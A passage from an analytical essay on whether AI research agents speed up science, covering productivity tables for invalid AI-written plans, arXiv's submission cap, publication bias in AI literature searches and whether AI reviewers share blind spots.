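|---|---|---|
| Execution is 70% of the work and becomes ten times faster; half the plans are invalid | 2.70 | 1.35 |
| Execution becomes 100 times faster | 3.26 | 1.63 |
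| Execution is only 50% of the work | 1.82 | 0.91 |
| Only a quarter of the plans are invalid | 2.70 | 2.03 |
| People check each project for ten days but half the plans are still invalid | 2.13 | 1.06 |
| The same checking raises the valid share to 80% | 2.13 | 1.70 |

Halving the share of invalid plans helps more than making execution another ten times faster. If execution was originally only half of the work, the team finishes almost twice as many projects but gets fewer valid results than before.

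Ten days of checking is worthwhile if it raises the share of valid plans above about 64%. A model could read the plans in much less time, but at the approval rates in SoundnessBench, the average model would raise that share only from 50% to about 55%.

The assumption that all the old plans were valid is too generous, because many people run underpowered experiments. If only 80% were valid, the gain in the first row would be 1.69 instead of 1.35.

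The calculation also leaves out the time a team saves by letting a model write the plan. Suppose planning took 10 of the 30 remaining days and the model does it almost instantly. Each project then takes 27 days, so the team works 3.7 times faster, but if half the plans are invalid, it produces only 1.85 valid results per 100 days. If people had kept planning and all their plans were valid, the team would have produced 2.7. Letting the model plan therefore yields more valid results only if at least 73% of its plans are valid.

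These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured what share of plans is invalid in ordinary use. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission aims to double scientific productivity within ten years, according to *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026). Under the first row's assumptions about speed, doubling valid output would require 74% of plans to be valid, even if checking took no extra time.

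### When a team can afford failed plans

Optimists can reply that a team would not spend a full project on every bad plan. It could have a model write several, run them all cheaply, and spend its own 30 days only on one that works. If a share $v$ of the plans is valid, the team needs $1/v$ attempts on average, and the time per valid result is

$$T = 30 + \frac{7 + h}{v} \ \text{days}$$

where $h$ is the number of days a person needs to judge each attempt. With half the plans valid and no human judgement needed, a valid result takes 44 days, so the team works 2.3 times faster than before. That is much better than the earlier gain of 1.35.

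| Share of plans that are valid | Gain if a program judges each attempt | Gain if a person needs five days per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Faster runs can make even a poor planner useful. If execution became 100 times faster, each run would take 0.7 days, and a planner with only one valid plan in ten would still give a gain of 2.7. But if a person had to work for five days on each attempt, the gain would fall to about 1.15, and the runs would account for very little of the total time.

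The optimists' reply is therefore right where a reliable test, such as a proof checker or a good simulator, can quickly reject failures and the plans fail for different reasons. A planner that repeats the same mistake will not succeed by trying more often.

A quick second attempt does not help with errors that look like successes, such as an unfair comparison that makes the new method seem to win. The team will stop looking and write up a false result instead of trying again.

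Liao and colleagues analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT, which gives some evidence of how much attention AI output needs. On average, the scientists followed up after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request required more expertise. Follow-ups include requests for clarification and revision as well as checking, and a scientist may also check an answer without typing anything. The study can't show how many hours checking takes, but requests that require more expertise seem to need more checking.

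In a survey of scientists, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The survey measured opinion, and the respondents were probably more enthusiastic than most scientists because they had all enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers.

### More papers than people can check

A false result can waste effort beyond the project that produced it, because other researchers may build on it. In the first row of the table, the team publishes as many invalid results as valid ones. If a later study relies on two of the team's results, chosen at random, the chance that both are valid is about 25%.

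OpenAI's mathematics papers show how errors spread from one paper to another. The company released a set of results from an internal model on October 6, 2026. The next day, The Rundown AI reports, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others. The correction came quickly, in a field where other people can check each step. An experimental paper with an unfair comparison could influence other work for much longer.

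arXiv, the server where researchers in many fields post papers before peer review, is already short of people to check submissions. Since October 1, it has allowed each submitter two submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The last of these batches generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

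Low-quality papers are another reason for the cap. 闻乐 (2026), a writer for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that arXiv is seeing more thin, narrow papers and more "salami papers", which divide one study into several. Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category rose more than sixfold in two years, while total submissions doubled.

Boboris attributes part of the measured growth in submissions to AI tools. This is plausible given the timing and the rise in submissions to the AI category, though more people also work on AI than before. The counts don't show what share of the new papers rests on bad experiments.

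The cap may do little to slow submissions. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) points out that it applies to the person who submits a paper and not to all its authors, so members of large groups can take turns submitting.

Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle of arXiv's submission limit, arguing that it ties the amount of science entering the record to the time volunteer moderators have, when researchers with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days. That is a fair complaint from a group with three good papers and only one person to submit them. But the number of papers does not measure how much science people are doing either, especially if some of them have split one study into several papers. Because rejected submissions count towards the limit, authors have a reason to send only their best work, though the limit does not help them recognise which work that is.

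### Missing null results

*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) argues that AI systems will also speed up an older problem, publication bias. Researchers publish positive results more often than null results, in which an experiment finds no clear effect. A model that learns from the published record, or searches it for ideas, will therefore get too favourable a picture of which hypotheses work.

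Chauhan defines the null result gap as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or hold up when other researchers repeat the study. In psychology, a large project repeated 100 studies, and about 36% held up. If the literature presents 92% of its hypotheses as successful, the gap is 0.56. Chauhan puts it at about 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology. These are rough estimates based on replication projects. A failed replication does not prove a hypothesis false, because the second study may have missed a real effect.

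The next step is an argument. A research system searches for papers, summarises them and scores the resulting ideas, and Chauhan suggests that each stage favours positive evidence:

$$1.4 \times 1.3 \times 1.2 \approx 2.18$$

Nobody has measured these factors in a working research system. Chauhan calls them first-order estimates and bases them loosely on related findings, such as a tendency of language models to overgeneralise when they summarise research. More cautious estimates give a product of 1.52 or 1.33. The definition requires every factor to be at least 1, so the product can't fall below 1 and the formula assumes that the system makes the bias worse. Multiplying the psychology gap by 2.18 gives 1.22, which is impossible for a difference between two shares. Chauhan accepts this and treats the result as an index. The 2.18 therefore doesn't mean that AI research systems produce 2.18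 times as many false findings.

The mechanism is still plausible, and it would directly affect planning. One example is ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use. Many early studies supported it, but a large multi-laboratory replication found little evidence for it. A system that retrieved only the early papers could propose ways to improve self-control based on the theory, with accurate citations, and a model judge might reward the proposal for being well supported. Every step would be reasonable given the papers retrieved, but the plan would rest on an effect that probably doesn't exist.

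There is better evidence that models overlook corrections to the literature. In one study that Chauhan cites, ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 reports on the quality of 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised other concerns, and none of the reports mentioned the retractions or concerns. This is a small, old model, and a newer one with a search tool would probably do better.

Chauhan proposes databases of null results that research systems can search, tests that penalise systems for relying on retracted papers, and a requirement to disclose which literature a system used. Agents could make the databases much easier to build, since they can write up a failed experiment with almost no effort. The proposed records would include the effect size and its confidence interval, so a later planner could tell an informative failure from an experiment that was too small.

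### Whether AI checkers share blind spots

If people can't check all this work, other agents could repeat the experiments. Jeannot argues that such replication may not be an independent check. Science corrects itself because the people who check a result have different training, equipment and incentives from those who produced it, so they tend to make different mistakes. Agents that run on the same model share its training data and blind spots. If a false result later enters the training data, later models may treat it as background knowledge and plan new experiments around it.

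The number of undetected errors depends heavily on how much the reviewers' mistakes overlap. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of flawed plans. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4%, or 40 out of 1,000 flawed plans. If they miss exactly the same plans, both will miss 200, and the second review will catch no additional errors.

Jeannot does not measure this overlap, and probably overstates how independent human checkers are. People in the same field read the same papers and learn the same habits, which is partly why so many results in psychology did not replicate. Jeannot also lists freedom from confirmation bias and from the blind spots of single disciplines among the advantages of AI. A model could lack some of a field's blind spots and have others of its own, but the agents in the shadow evaluations seemed to show confirmation bias when they stuck to their early conclusions.

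The overlap would be fairly easy to measure. Luo and colleagues have already built sets of research projects, half of which contain a known fault. Researchers could have two copies of one model audit each project separately, then have two models from different companies do the same, and count the faults that both auditors in each pair missed. If the mixed pair missed far fewer, research systems could improve their checks just by using another company's model as the reviewer. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so the mixed pair might do little better.
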